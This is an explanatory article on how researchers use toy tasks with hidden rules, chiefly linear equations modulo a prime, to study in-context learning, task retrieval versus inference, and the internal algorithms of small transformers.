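# Toy tasks with hidden discrete rules for studying in-context learning in transformers

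## In-context learning, hidden variables and how a toy task is built

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with its weights unchanged. Large language models such as GPT-3 have this ability. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", which the model continues with "dog". The two completed pairs are enough to convey the rule, without an instruction to translate or any retraining.

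Two different processes could produce that "dog". In task retrieval, the network may have stored the task "translate French into English" during training and used the examples only to identify it. In task inference, it may have worked out the rule from the examples themselves, using a method that would work equally well for a rule absent from its training data. Garg and colleagues could not say how much large models do of each. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) points out that the web text used to train language models is too large and complex, and the range of tasks wanted from them too vague, for a clean analysis.

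Researchers therefore train small transformers from scratch on artificial sequences. A hidden variable, which is not part of the network's input, determines the rule behind each sequence. It may be the pair of coefficients in an equation modulo a prime, the multiplication table of a group, or the choice among K Markov chains (random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one). Each value of the hidden variable defines one task. Tasks that occur in training are called seen and all others unseen, though many papers use "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" instead. Task diversity is the number of different tasks in the training data.

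Some researchers use "in-context learning" more broadly, for any improvement in prediction that comes from earlier parts of the prompt. This broader sense is more useful for Markov chains, where the prompt has no question-and-answer pairs and the earlier symbols serve as the examples.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, the units of its input: pieces of words in a language model, single numbers or symbols in a toy task. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, 256 numbers long in the networks of Garg and colleagues. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its state after layer ℓ, leaving aside some rescaling steps, as

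h(ℓ) = h(0) + Σ [Attn(k) + MLP(k)], with k running from 1 to ℓ,

where h(0) is the embedding and Attn(k) and MLP(k) are the outputs of the two parts of layer k. The residual stream does no processing of its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a channel through which the layers communicate. The plain addition is convenient for research, because an experimenter can remove or replace one term of the sum and watch what changes further on.

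Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier positions, then turns these dot products into weights that add up to one. It uses the weights to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the residual stream of the current position. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. The other part of the layer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix.

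After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream at each position into a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the actual next token, usually by minimizing the negative logarithm of that probability. After training, the weights stay fixed, so any adaptation to a new prompt must occur in the activations, the numbers the network computes while processing that prompt.

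The induction head is the simplest known circuit of this kind. Suppose that a sequence contains A followed by B, and later A again.

1. A head in an early layer copies the identity of the preceding token, A, into the residual stream at B.
2. A head in a later layer, working at the second A, finds the position whose "previous token" matches the current token. That position is B's, and the head copies B into the prediction.

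The circuit needs two layers because B and the second A share no information at the start, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer transformers without MLPs. They tested the heads on repeated blocks of random tokens, where knowing which tokens usually go together could not help, and the heads still attended to the right places. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) extends the claim to large models and argues that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally. However, a basic induction head can only repeat what followed the current token last time, and most toy tasks require more.

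### The recipe

The equation z = ax + by mod p, used as a task in *Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024), illustrates the steps. Here p is a prime number, set to 29 in the paper, and "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. The hidden variable is the pair of coefficients (a, b).

1. Choose the set of hidden values. Each coefficient can be any whole number from 0 to p − 1, so there are p² pairs, or 841 when p is 29.
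2. Withhold some of these values. The experimenter trains the network on part of the list and keeps the remaining pairs for testing.
3. Withhold some inputs as well. There are p² possible inputs (x, y), and a share of them never appears in any training sequence.
4. Draw one hidden value per sequence and generate every example in the sequence from it. With p = 5 and (a, b) = (1, 1), the inputs (1, 2) and (1, 0) have the answers 3 and 1, so the sequence begins 1 2 3 1 0 1.
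5. Hide the value. The network receives the numbers in the sequence and nothing that names (1, 1).
6. Decide which positions count towards the loss.

The last step is to choose which tokens to score, which depends on which ones are predictable. In the modular task, x and y are random, so no network can predict them, and He and colleagues score only every third token, the answer z. In a Markov chain, each token depends at least partly on the one before it, so every position is scored. Scoring many positions also yields more data. Raventós and colleagues note that a sequence with K examples contains K separate problems, all with the same hidden value and each with one more example than the last. A single pass through the network therefore shows how its accuracy changes as the prompt grows.

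Steps 2 and 3 give four kinds of test sequence, since the task and the inputs can each be seen or unseen. A network that has memorised only answers does well only when both are seen. One that has memorised coefficients can also handle unseen inputs, but only for seen tasks. To solve an unseen task on unseen inputs, a network needs a way to get the rule from the prompt. Even an unseen task is new only in its coefficients, because the network was trained on many other linear equations modulo the same prime.

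*A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) reuses the same equation modulo 29, with 32 examples per sequence and 256 unseen tasks for testing. Other researchers vary the setup. In one task from *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026), the hidden value is the list of six probabilities of a loaded die, and the sequence is a series of rolls. This task has no input to withhold, and even a network that had identified the die exactly could not predict the next roll with certainty.

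### Two ideal predictors

Since the experimenters wrote the program that generates the sequences, they can also calculate the best possible prediction at every position. Let S be a set of hidden values h, and let π(h) be the prior probability of h, its chance of being the right one before the prompt begins. The Bayesian predictor first updates these chances in the light of the prompt:

P(h | prompt) = π(h) · P(prompt | h) / Σ π(h′) · P(prompt | h′)

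It then averages the predictions of the individual tasks, with the updated chances as weights:

P(v | prompt) = Σ P(v | h, prompt) · P(h | prompt)

Both sums run over S, and v is a candidate for the next token. The formula describes perfect task retrieval if S contains only the training tasks, and perfect task inference if S contains every possible task. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls the first the memorising predictor and the second the generalising predictor. If the hidden variable is continuous, the generalising predictor integrates instead of summing.

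For a task without noise, the formulas reduce to counting. If a hidden value contradicts any example so far, its updated probability is zero. If all values started out equally likely, the probability of an answer is the share of the remaining values that give it.

Next-token training favours the memorising predictor, because no predictor can do better on the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues infer from this that those of their networks that solved unseen tasks had a higher training loss than the memorising predictor. In the modular task the extra loss is small and comes from the first few examples. Once the prompt has narrowed the whole list of coefficients to a single pair, and that pair is a training task, the two predictors agree.

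Researchers measure how far a trained network's outputs are from those of each predictor to see which one it resembles. Wurgaft and colleagues combine the two distances into one score, which is 0 if the network matches the generalising predictor and 1 if it matches the memorising one. The score compares only outputs, and a network can produce the same probabilities as the formula without computing the sum internally.

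### A worked example modulo 5

With p = 5 there are 25 possible pairs of coefficients. Suppose training covered only three of them, (3, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the prompt opens with the example (1, 2) → 3. The coefficients must then satisfy a + 2b = 3 mod 5. Each of the five values of b allows exactly one value of a, so five pairs remain.

| Coefficients (a, b) | In training? | Answer to (2, 2) | Answer to (2, 4) | Answer to (1, 0) |
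|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | yes | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | yes | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 2) | no | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| (2, 3) | no | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 4) | no | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The training task (2, 2) does not fit, because 2·1 + 2·2 = 6, which leaves remainder 1, not 3. The only remaining candidates for a network limited to its training tasks are (3, 0) and (1, 1).

The query is the last input, and its answer is missing. (It is unrelated to the query vectors of an attention head.) If the query is (2, 2), the memorising predictor gives probability one half to each of the answers 1 and 4, while the generalising predictor gives one fifth to each of the five possible answers. If the sequence comes from a training task, the memorising predictor has a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69), lower than the generalising predictor's ln 5 (about 1.61). If the hidden pair is instead (4, 2), the right answer is 2, and the memorising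 predictor gives it zero probability.

The query (2, 4) is different because it is twice the example (1, 2). Its answer must be twice 3, which is 6, or 1 modulo 5, whatever the coefficients are. Both predictors answer 1 with certainty, so a correct response from a network is not evidence for either. The same holds for all five multiples of (1, 2) among the 25 inputs. On each of the other 20, the five surviving coefficient pairs give five different answers. Tests of a network on this task need to score the two kinds of query separately, because the easy ones can inflate its overall accuracy.

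A second example, (1, 0) → 1, gives a = 1. Then 1 + 2b = 3, so b = 1. Both predictors now output 4 for the query (2, 2).

If the second example had been (1, 0) → 4, the only remaining pair would have been (4, 2), which is not a training task. The generalising predictor would work as before, but the memorising predictor would have no candidates left, so its formula would divide zero by zero. Only an experiment can show what a real network would do in this case.

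A basic induction head does not help here either. The full sequence is 1 2 3 1 0 1 2 2, and the network has to predict the next number. Earlier in the sequence, 2 was followed once by 3 and once by 2. Copying either gives a wrong answer, because the right one, 4, has not yet appeared.

### The contrast with linear regression

He and colleagues modelled their task on in-context linear regression, an older task whose hidden variable is continuous. For each sequence, Garg and colleagues drew a hidden vector w of 20 real numbers from a normal distribution, drew the inputs x in the same way, and set y = w·x. They trained a 12-layer transformer to predict y and scored it by squared error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) remarks that linear regression is appealing because statisticians already know the natural answers. The best method here is least squares. Fewer than 20 examples are too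 few to determine w, so the best guess then uses only the part of w that lies in the directions the examples cover.

The network stayed close to least squares at every prompt length. Its squared error (divided by the number of dimensions) was 0.02 with 20 examples, where least squares makes no error, and 0.0006 with 40.

Garg and colleagues then asked whether the network was using stored vectors. Training had used 32 million vectors, and the best of these would have given an average error of about 0.2. The network's error with 40 examples was below 0.001, so storage could not explain the result. However, a network that always answered zero would have an error of about 1, so a stored vector near the right one would remove about four fifths of the error. For inputs like these, the expected squared error of a wrong vector is its squared distance from the right one, so any move closer to the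 right vector reduces the error.

Modular arithmetic has no near misses of this sort. Any wrong pair of coefficients agrees with the right pair on exactly p of the p² inputs, a share of 1/p, which is the accuracy of blind guessing. If the right pair is (1, 1), then (1, 2) scores no better than (4, 3). A network can still lower its loss by eliminating candidates, for example by narrowing five to two, but not by making a guess that is numerically closer to the right pair.

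The difference matters because a leading account of in-context regression depends on gradual improvement. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer, with the step that normalises its weights left out, can carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Start from the guess w = 0. One step on the squared error over N examples, with step size η, gives the prediction

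ŷ = (η/N) · Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query).

This has the form of an attention head. It takes the dot product of the query input with each earlier input, then adds up the earlier answers, weighted by those products. The layers that von Oswald and colleagues trained on regression closely matched this construction, and models with more layers did better than plain gradient descent. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved that no single layer of this simplified kind can do better than one step of gradient descent on such data. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

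It is hard to see how the same method could find coefficients modulo p. A small step from a = 1 towards a = 2 leads to no better answer, and often to no meaningful one. He and colleagues accordingly describe the solution that their networks found as qualitatively different from the one in regression. (Gradient descent still trains the weights in both cases. The question is what the trained network computes when it reads a prompt.)

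The discrete design also makes the boundary between old and new tasks sharper, because a single contradictory example rules out a candidate in the modular task. Raventós and colleagues instead trained networks on a finite list of regression vectors with noisy answers. Their memorising predictor weights each stored vector by exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the vector's total squared error on the examples and σ² is the noise variance. This weight is never zero, so on an unseen task the predictor still outputs a blend of the stored vectors that fit best.

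### Tools for looking inside

Comparing the network's outputs with the two predictors does not show how the network computes them, so researchers also examine its activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read some quantity, such as the coefficient a, from the residual stream. If the probe succeeds, the residual stream contains that information in an accessible form, but Barez et al. stress that probing alone is correlational, because the network may not use the information. Principal component analysis finds the few directions along which a set of activations varies most, so that vectors with hundreds of entries can be plotted in two dimensions. He et al. used it to plot the outputs of single attention heads for different pairs of numbers, though a clear pattern in such a plot is also only correlational evidence.

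Finding out what a component does requires interfering with it. Ablation switches the component off, usually by setting its output to zero, to test whether the network needs it. The test needs a control, because almost any damage may hurt performance. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences, while zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect.

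Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. In the modulo 5 example, one could run the network on the query (2, 2) twice, first with examples from the task (1, 1), where the answer is 4, and then with examples from (3, 0), where the answer is 1. If copying one head's output from the first run into the second changes the answer from 1 to 4, that output carries information about the task and the rest of the network uses it. Barez and colleagues caution that such an experiment can establish one causal path and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

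Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream to change the output in a particular way. The vector is often a task vector, a direction or point in the activations that encodes which task the network is performing. Yan et al. use "task vector" only in this sense. He et al. use it for the coefficients (a, b) themselves, which are part of the data whether or not any network represents them.

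## Linear equations modulo 29: when networks solve rules they never saw

He et al. (NeurIPS 2024) trained transformers on some of the 841 tasks of the form z = ax + by mod 29 and tested them on others. They mainly wanted to know how many tasks a network must train on before it can solve an equation with new coefficients.

Every training sequence contains 32 examples, or 96 tokens. The networks have 2, 4 or 6 layers, with four attention heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream, giving about 3 million weights per layer. Training ran for 200,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences, or about 205 million sequences. Random guessing would be right 3.4% of the time.

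### Four outcomes

He and colleagues sorted the trained networks by whether they passed the tests with unseen inputs, unseen tasks or both. A network passed a test if its accuracy on the last answer in the sequence was at least 75%. An unseen input is a new pair of numbers, but each number appears in many training pairs.

| Name of the outcome in the paper | Seen tasks, unseen inputs | Unseen tasks, seen inputs | Unseen tasks, unseen inputs |
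|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution memorisation | fail | fail | fail |
| In-distribution generalisation | pass | fail | fail |
| Out-of-distribution memorisation | pass | pass | fail |
| Out-of-distribution generalisation | pass | pass | pass |

The third name is a little misleading, since such a network does adapt to new rules, though only on input pairs it saw in training. The 75% threshold is also low, since a network in the bottom row can still get one answer in four wrong.

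### More tasks, more inputs

The paper's central result is a phase diagram, which shows which outcome occurs for each combination of the number of training tasks and the share of the 841 inputs that appear in training.

Showing the network more of the inputs helps it handle unseen inputs on tasks it has seen. This matches earlier work on grokking, in which a network trained on a single modular equation first memorises its training answers and only much later, abruptly, gets the withheld ones right. The amount of data also drives that change from memorising to generalising.

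Accuracy on unseen tasks depends mainly on the number of training tasks. The six-layer networks begin to solve unseen tasks at about 256 training tasks, or 30% of all possible tasks. As this ability appears, accuracy on the training data falls. He et al. interpret the fall as a sign that the network has switched from picking out a stored task to working out the coefficients from the prompt. The fall may also have a simpler cause. The total number of training sequences is fixed, so increasing the number of tasks leaves fewer sequences for each, about 800,000 with 256 tasks compared with 6.4 million with 32.

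The loss on unseen tasks as the prompt grows is better evidence for a change of method. It also shows what a real network does when the prompt contradicts every training task, which the worked example modulo 5 left open. In networks trained on few tasks, the loss rises as examples are added, meaning that the networks assign less probability to the right answer. In networks trained on 512 tasks, the loss falls steadily. In the four-layer network trained on 256 tasks, it jumps after the first example and then drops.

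The memorising predictor would produce this kind of jump. One example typically leaves 29 of the 841 coefficient pairs consistent with it, and with 256 training tasks, about nine of those 29 are training tasks. On any query that is not a multiple of the example, the 29 pairs give 29 different answers. If the true pair is unseen, none of the nine gives the right answer, and a blend of them does worse than a blind guess. The memorising predictor cannot explain the later drop, because a list of training tasks never contains the true pair, however long the prompt gets.

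The phase diagrams show the best of three random seeds (different random starting weights), with early stopping, so the network used is not always the one from the end of training. They therefore show where the ability can arise, but give little information about how reliably it does. He and colleagues probably used so few seeds because of the computing required. They put it at 90 GPU-days for a phase diagram and its training curves, with about as much again for exploration.

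### Two, four and six layers

He and colleagues report that a network needs at least two layers to solve unseen tasks, though they present results only for two, four and six. Unlike the deeper networks, the two-layer network goes straight from memorising to solving unseen tasks, without first generalising on seen tasks only, and its accuracy on the training data falls steeply at that point. According to an appendix, the pattern of four outcomes also holds at other depths, so the missing stage may be a matter of degree. The two-layer network also needs more training tasks. With 256, it fails on unseen tasks at the end of training, while the four-layer network succeeds. With 512, the four-layer network gets almost everything right after about ten examples, while the two-layer network still makes many mistakes, for reasons discussed in the next section.

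They attribute these differences to limited capacity, but it is not clear what kind of capacity. With 256 tasks and 60% of the inputs, there are about 129,000 distinct answers to memorise, which is not much for a network with some 6 million weights. A two-layer network may instead have too few successive steps of computation. All the networks have the same width, so adding layers also adds weights, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The comparison also relies on training settings that the researchers tuned for two layers and reused for the deeper networks.

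### An ability that fades

In the six-layer network trained on 256 tasks and 60% of the inputs, accuracy on unseen tasks rises and then falls as training continues, a pattern called transient generalisation. By the end of training, the network has gone back to mostly memorising.

He et al. suggest that a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete in the network, and that the memorising one is suppressed early but eventually dominates. They base this on the shape of the loss and accuracy curves, and did not isolate the two circuits or observe one displacing the other.

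Depth matters less here than the paper's main text implies. The four-layer network shows no fading in the main text, but an appendix includes training curves for four-layer runs in which the ability appears and then fades. The fading disappears as the number of tasks or the share of inputs increases. It seems to occur in the border region of the phase diagram, where the data are only just varied enough, and the six-layer network with 256 tasks is in that region.

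The training loss doesn't show this effect, so anyone training such a network has to test it on withheld tasks to know when to stop. A later section, on what decides whether a network retrieves a known task or infers a new one, discusses why networks can come to rely on memorising late in training.

### How much the training data were arranged to help

He and colleagues had trouble getting the networks to learn. In their first attempts, the loss typically stuck at about 3.0, which corresponds to a probability of about 5% for the right answer. Guessing uniformly among 29 answers gives a loss of ln 29, or 3.37, so these networks had learned very little. The researchers made several changes before training succeeded.

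The first concerns which tasks go into training. They chose tasks in fours by what they call a rectangular rule, which combines two values of a with two values of b. For example, the values 2 and 3 for a and 5 and 7 for b give four tasks: (2, 5), (2, 7), (3, 5) and (3, 7). These are the corners of a rectangle on a grid of a against b. They reasoned that a network should learn a new pair more easily if it can already handle one of the two coefficients.

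They also balanced the batches so that each contained every training task equally often. Without this, training tended to settle on a solution that handled a few tasks and memorised the rest. Some unevenness remained even with all the changes in place. In one four-layer run with 256 tasks, the network learned six tasks almost instantly and the others only later.

Finally, all tasks in a batch share the same inputs. With 256 tasks and 1,024 sequences, each batch has only four different lists of inputs, and each list appears 256 times, once with each task's answers. Those 256 sequences differ only because of the coefficients. The researchers believe that this avoids confusing the network with the same input at different positions within a batch.

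The balanced batches and shared inputs appear to be essential, since He and colleagues write that they could not make the networks train without them. The evidence that the rectangles are needed is weaker. He and colleagues ran one comparison in which they picked the tasks at random and kept the rest of the design, but they only plot the results and do not discuss them. The comparison is also loose, because it used a lower learning rate and two seeds instead of three.

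Training also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It was set to 2.0, which removes 0.03% of each weight per step at the highest learning rate. The researchers tried values from 0.5 to 5 for the two-layer network, and they report no run without weight decay. Because weight decay penalises large weights, it could plausibly favour one compact method over many stored answers, but this experiment doesn't test that.

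### Larger primes and an independent rerun

Six-layer networks can also solve unseen tasks modulo 37 and 47, but they need more training tasks to do so. He and colleagues attribute this to difficulty. The number of possible tasks also grows, from 841 modulo 29 to 1,369 modulo 37 and 2,209 modulo 47. The number of inputs grows too, while the prompt still holds 32 examples. He and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of tasks but do not say whether the number of training tasks needed stays a constant share of all possible tasks.

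Abdessamed Qchohi and Simone Rossi repeated the experiment modulo 29 in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*. They trained six-layer networks on 32 to 512 tasks and 30% to 80% of the inputs. They halved the weight decay to 1.0 and also halved the number of training steps to 100,000, except at the largest number of tasks. They ran four seeds and reported the median, a stricter standard than the best of three.

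The threshold held up for seen inputs. Networks trained on 256 or 512 tasks were highly accurate on unseen tasks with these inputs, whatever share of all inputs they had trained on. With unseen inputs, networks succeeded on unseen tasks only at the highest numbers of training tasks, and success also depended on the share of inputs. When Qchohi and Rossi switched to a training method that learns a range of values for each weight, networks needed nearly the largest share tried. So the step from the third outcome in the table to the fourth is less reliable than the original phase diagram might suggest.

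They kept the rectangular rule and the shared inputs in every run, so their results do not show whether either is necessary. They also did not look for fading. With 256 tasks, their networks could still handle unseen tasks on seen inputs at the end of training. But they trained the networks for half as long as in the original study, where the fading was on unseen inputs.

They were studying uncertainty, so they took a trained network, drew several sets of weights close to the trained ones and compared the resulting predictions. They measured the entropy (spread) of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. This difference is large when slightly different versions of the network each give a confident answer but disagree. It dropped sharply at 256 and 512 tasks, along with the rise in accuracy on unseen tasks, and during training it peaked before accuracy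 had risen. Computing it doesn't require the right answers, so it could serve as a warning signal where no labelled test set exists.

### Is this skill composition?

The original paper has "skill composition" in its title, and according to its introduction, the network finds a general solution by combining the tasks it has already solved. One natural reading is that the network learns to handle each value of a and each value of b, then solves an unseen pair by combining what it learned about the two values.

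The training data certainly allow this. Suppose the rectangles are drawn at random. A given value of a then misses any one rectangle with probability 27/29, and misses all 64 of the rectangles that make up 256 tasks with probability of about 1%. The same goes for b. So around 98% of unseen pairs consist of two coefficients that each occurred in training, in the same position, in other pairs. The answers to unseen tasks can even be built by simple arithmetic from the answers to seen ones, because

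(ax + by) = (ax + b′y) + (a′x + by) − (a′x + b′y).

If three corners of a rectangle in the grid are training tasks, the fourth is a combination of those three. When training tasks cover 30% of the grid, a typical unseen pair is the fourth corner of roughly twenty such rectangles.

But having seen both coefficients in their positions is not enough for a network to solve an unseen pair. The same calculation for 128 tasks, or 32 rectangles, gives a 90% chance that a coefficient has occurred in its position, so the network has seen both coefficients in about four fifths of unseen pairs. It would pass the 75% line at 128 tasks if that were enough, but it doesn't, so something else must change between 128 and 256 tasks.

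Nobody has tested whether a network must see each value of a and b during training. One test would be to remove all 57 pairs in which a or b equals 7 from training, then test on exactly those pairs. He and colleagues withheld only combinations of values, and *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) did the same in a related task with nested powers. There is some reason to expect that a network would pass, because the coefficients never appear in the prompt and a network can answer many queries by rescaling or adding earlier examples without representing a or b. In that case, it would not matter which values had occurred in training.

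Theory offers a rough idea of how many tasks a learner should need if it does work with separate halves. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, consider tasks made of T steps, each chosen from D options, so that there are D^T tasks in total. They prove that a suitable learner can handle all of them, with a failure rate of at most 2%, after training on

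n ≥ D · ln(100·D·T)

randomly chosen tasks. With that many tasks, the chance that any option is missing from the training data is below 1%. For the modular equation D = 29 and T = 2, and the formula gives about 251, strikingly close to the observed 256. This is probably a coincidence. The factor of 100 reflects the failure rate that the proof tolerates, and the theorem is about an idealised learner with unlimited data on each training task, which also sees the result of every intermediate step. Here that would mean seeing ax before ax + by, and the networks modulo 29 see only the final answer.

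Abedsoltan and colleagues' own transformers failed on a parity task when the training data left out the intermediate steps. Each input is ten bits, two secret positions define the rule, and the answer is 1 if exactly one of the bits in those positions is 1. This is also a linear equation, but modulo 2 and with ten coefficients, two of which equal 1 and the rest 0. On unseen pairs of positions, the transformers did only slightly better than chance, however many tasks they had trained on. They became nearly perfect when the training data included the intermediate step.

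The two results look contradictory, since the networks modulo 29 generalised without intermediate steps. The number of tasks may explain the difference. There are only 45 ways to choose two positions out of ten, so the parity networks had far fewer than 256 tasks to train on. The helpful batches may have mattered too. No experiment so far has varied these factors one at a time. Abedsoltan and colleagues also found that adversarially chosen training tasks can spoil generalisation even when training covers nearly all combinations and includes the intermediate steps. The number of training tasks therefore doesn't fully describe their diversity, and the threshold of 256 holds for tasks chosen in rectangles.

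"Composition" can also refer to the operations inside the network, where a part that multiplies and a part that adds might work together on any task. Accuracy on unseen pairs can't show whether this happens, so researchers have to look at the activations. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) does this for a simpler problem, in which a small transformer adds numbers modulo a fixed base. The numbers appear either directly or through variables assigned in the prompt. The network handled combinations of variables and numbers absent from training, and it used the same MLP for the addition in both cases. This is fairly direct evidence of a reusable part, although the rule was always addition and the network did not have to infer it. For the equation modulo 29, He and colleagues name three such skills: encoding the numbers in a form suited to modular arithmetic, multiplying them and adding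 them. The evidence is good for the first two but noticeably weaker for addition.

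## How the modular arithmetic networks compute their answers

Researchers had worked out how small networks learn a single fixed rule, such as addition modulo a prime, before He and colleagues gave transformers a rule that changes from one sequence to the next. This earlier work explains why researchers look for circles inside networks that do arithmetic, and it shows what good evidence for such a mechanism looks like.

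### Adding on a circle

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers to fill in missing entries of operation tables, mostly modulo 97. In one run on half of the division table, the network got almost all the training answers right within 1,000 steps but took close to a million to get the withheld ones right. The researchers coined the term "grokking" for this delayed generalization.

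These networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so they could learn the relationships between numbers only from the equations. When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network trained on addition, the numbers formed a loop in which each step added 8.

A circle suits this arithmetic because numbers modulo p wrap around, like hours on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer uses the circle to compute x + y mod 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023).

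1. The embedding stores each number n as the cosine and sine of the angle wn, where w = 2πk/113. This puts n at a point on a circle. The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers go round the circle.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two inputs with the school formula cos(w(x + y)) = cos(wx)·cos(wy) − sin(wx)·sin(wy), and with the matching formula for the sine. The result is the point at the sum of the two angles.
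3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(x + y − c)). This is largest when c equals x + y mod 113.

The network used sines and cosines, which researchers call Fourier features, at five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so it falls well behind the right answer when the network adds up the scores.

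Nanda and colleagues then tested their account by intervening on the network. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything else lowered the loss by 70%. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with values from simple formulas in sines and cosines, and accuracy did not change. These results are causal evidence that the network depends on the five frequencies and not on the rest.

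Knowing the mechanism also let them watch it develop. The circular circuit grew between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while accuracy on withheld sums stayed low. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. In the six-layer networks with transient generalisation, memorising seems to win in the end instead. (Weight decay is not always necessary for grokking. The networks modulo 113 needed it or some other regularisation, but the million-step division run used none.)

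Since *Grokking* and the papers that followed it, researchers have expected to find circles in these networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) treats the circles as established and studies how they arise in training. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same addition task. A circle in a new network is therefore a good clue to its method, but the method still needs to be tested separately.

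### Two ways to answer from examples

When the coefficients in z = ax + by mod 29 are hidden, a network has to infer the answer from the examples, whereas a network that only adds can store the rule in its weights. He et al. propose two algorithms for inferring the answer, and the task a = b = 6 shows how they differ.

In ratio matching, the network finds an earlier example whose input can be multiplied by some number to give the query, then multiplies that example's answer by the same number. The input (2, 3) has the answer 1, because 6·2 + 6·3 = 30, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 29. The query (4, 6) is twice (2, 3), so its answer is twice 1, or 2. The network can use this method without working out that a and b are both 6.

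Ratio matching can't answer the query (3, 3), because it is not a multiple of (2, 3). In modular regression, the network builds the query out of several examples. If the prompt also contains (1, 0) → 6, the answer is 1 + 6 = 7, because (3, 3) = (2, 3) + (1, 0). Applying the rule directly gives the same answer, since 6·3 + 6·3 = 36, which is 7 modulo 29.

Usually the network would have to rescale the examples before adding them. With two examples (x₁, y₁) → z₁ and (x₂, y₂) → z₂, it needs constants c₁ and c₂ such that

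c₁(x₁, y₁) + c₂(x₂, y₂) = (x, y) mod p,

and the answer is then c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ mod p. Take the query (0, 1) with the same two examples. The second coordinate requires 3c₁ = 1, so c₁ is 10, because 3·10 = 30. The first coordinate requires 2·10 + c₂ = 0, so c₂ is −20, or 9. The answer is 10·1 + 9·6 = 64, which leaves remainder 6.

Modular regression solves a pair of equations exactly, so it involves no gradual fitting despite its name. Ratio matching needs the first two of the three skills that He and colleagues list: a suitable encoding of the numbers, and multiplication. Modular regression also needs the third, addition.

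### How far ratio matching reaches

If a network can scale examples but cannot combine them, k examples with k different ratios of y to x determine the answers for only 28k + 1 of the 841 inputs. Each example covers the 28 nonzero multiples of its input modulo 29, including the input itself, and inputs with different ratios have no nonzero multiples in common. The remaining input is (0, 0), whose answer is always 0. There are 30 possible ratios, including the one for inputs with x = 0, so one example of each ratio covers all 28·30 + 1 = 841 inputs.

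| Examples, all with different ratios | Inputs settled by ratio matching | Share of all inputs | Inputs settled by modular regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 3% | 29 |
| 2 | 57 | 7% | 841 |
| 5 | 141 | 17% | 841 |
| 10 | 281 | 33% | 841 |
| 20 | 561 | 67% | 841 |
| 30 | 841 | 100% | 841 |

These figures are calculated from the definitions, not measured on any network. They show that the two algorithms agree after one example but differ greatly after two.

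In practice ratio matching does slightly worse than the table, because randomly drawn examples sometimes repeat a ratio. The last query in a sequence follows 31 examples. The chance that at least one of them has the right ratio is 1 − (29/30)³¹, or about 65%, and lucky guesses when none does add about one percentage point. Ratio matching alone would fall short of the 75% accuracy that counts as a pass in the phase diagram, so a network that passes on unseen tasks must be doing at least some combining.

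### What the networks get right

To see which algorithm a network follows, He and colleagues gave it some examples from the task (6, 6), which it had not been trained on, then asked it for the answer to each of the 841 inputs. They plotted the results on a 29-by-29 grid and removed the inputs that ratio matching explains. Any correct answers that remain are evidence of combining.

After one example, the networks solved only multiples of that example's input, as both algorithms predict. As the number of examples grew, the four-layer network solved more and more inputs that were not multiples of any example. The two-layer network did much worse on these. In the abstract of their published paper, He and colleagues report an "algorithmic shift in deeper models" from ratio matching to modular regression as the number of examples increases. The two-layer network never completes this shift, which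 explains why it makes many mistakes even after training on 512 tasks.

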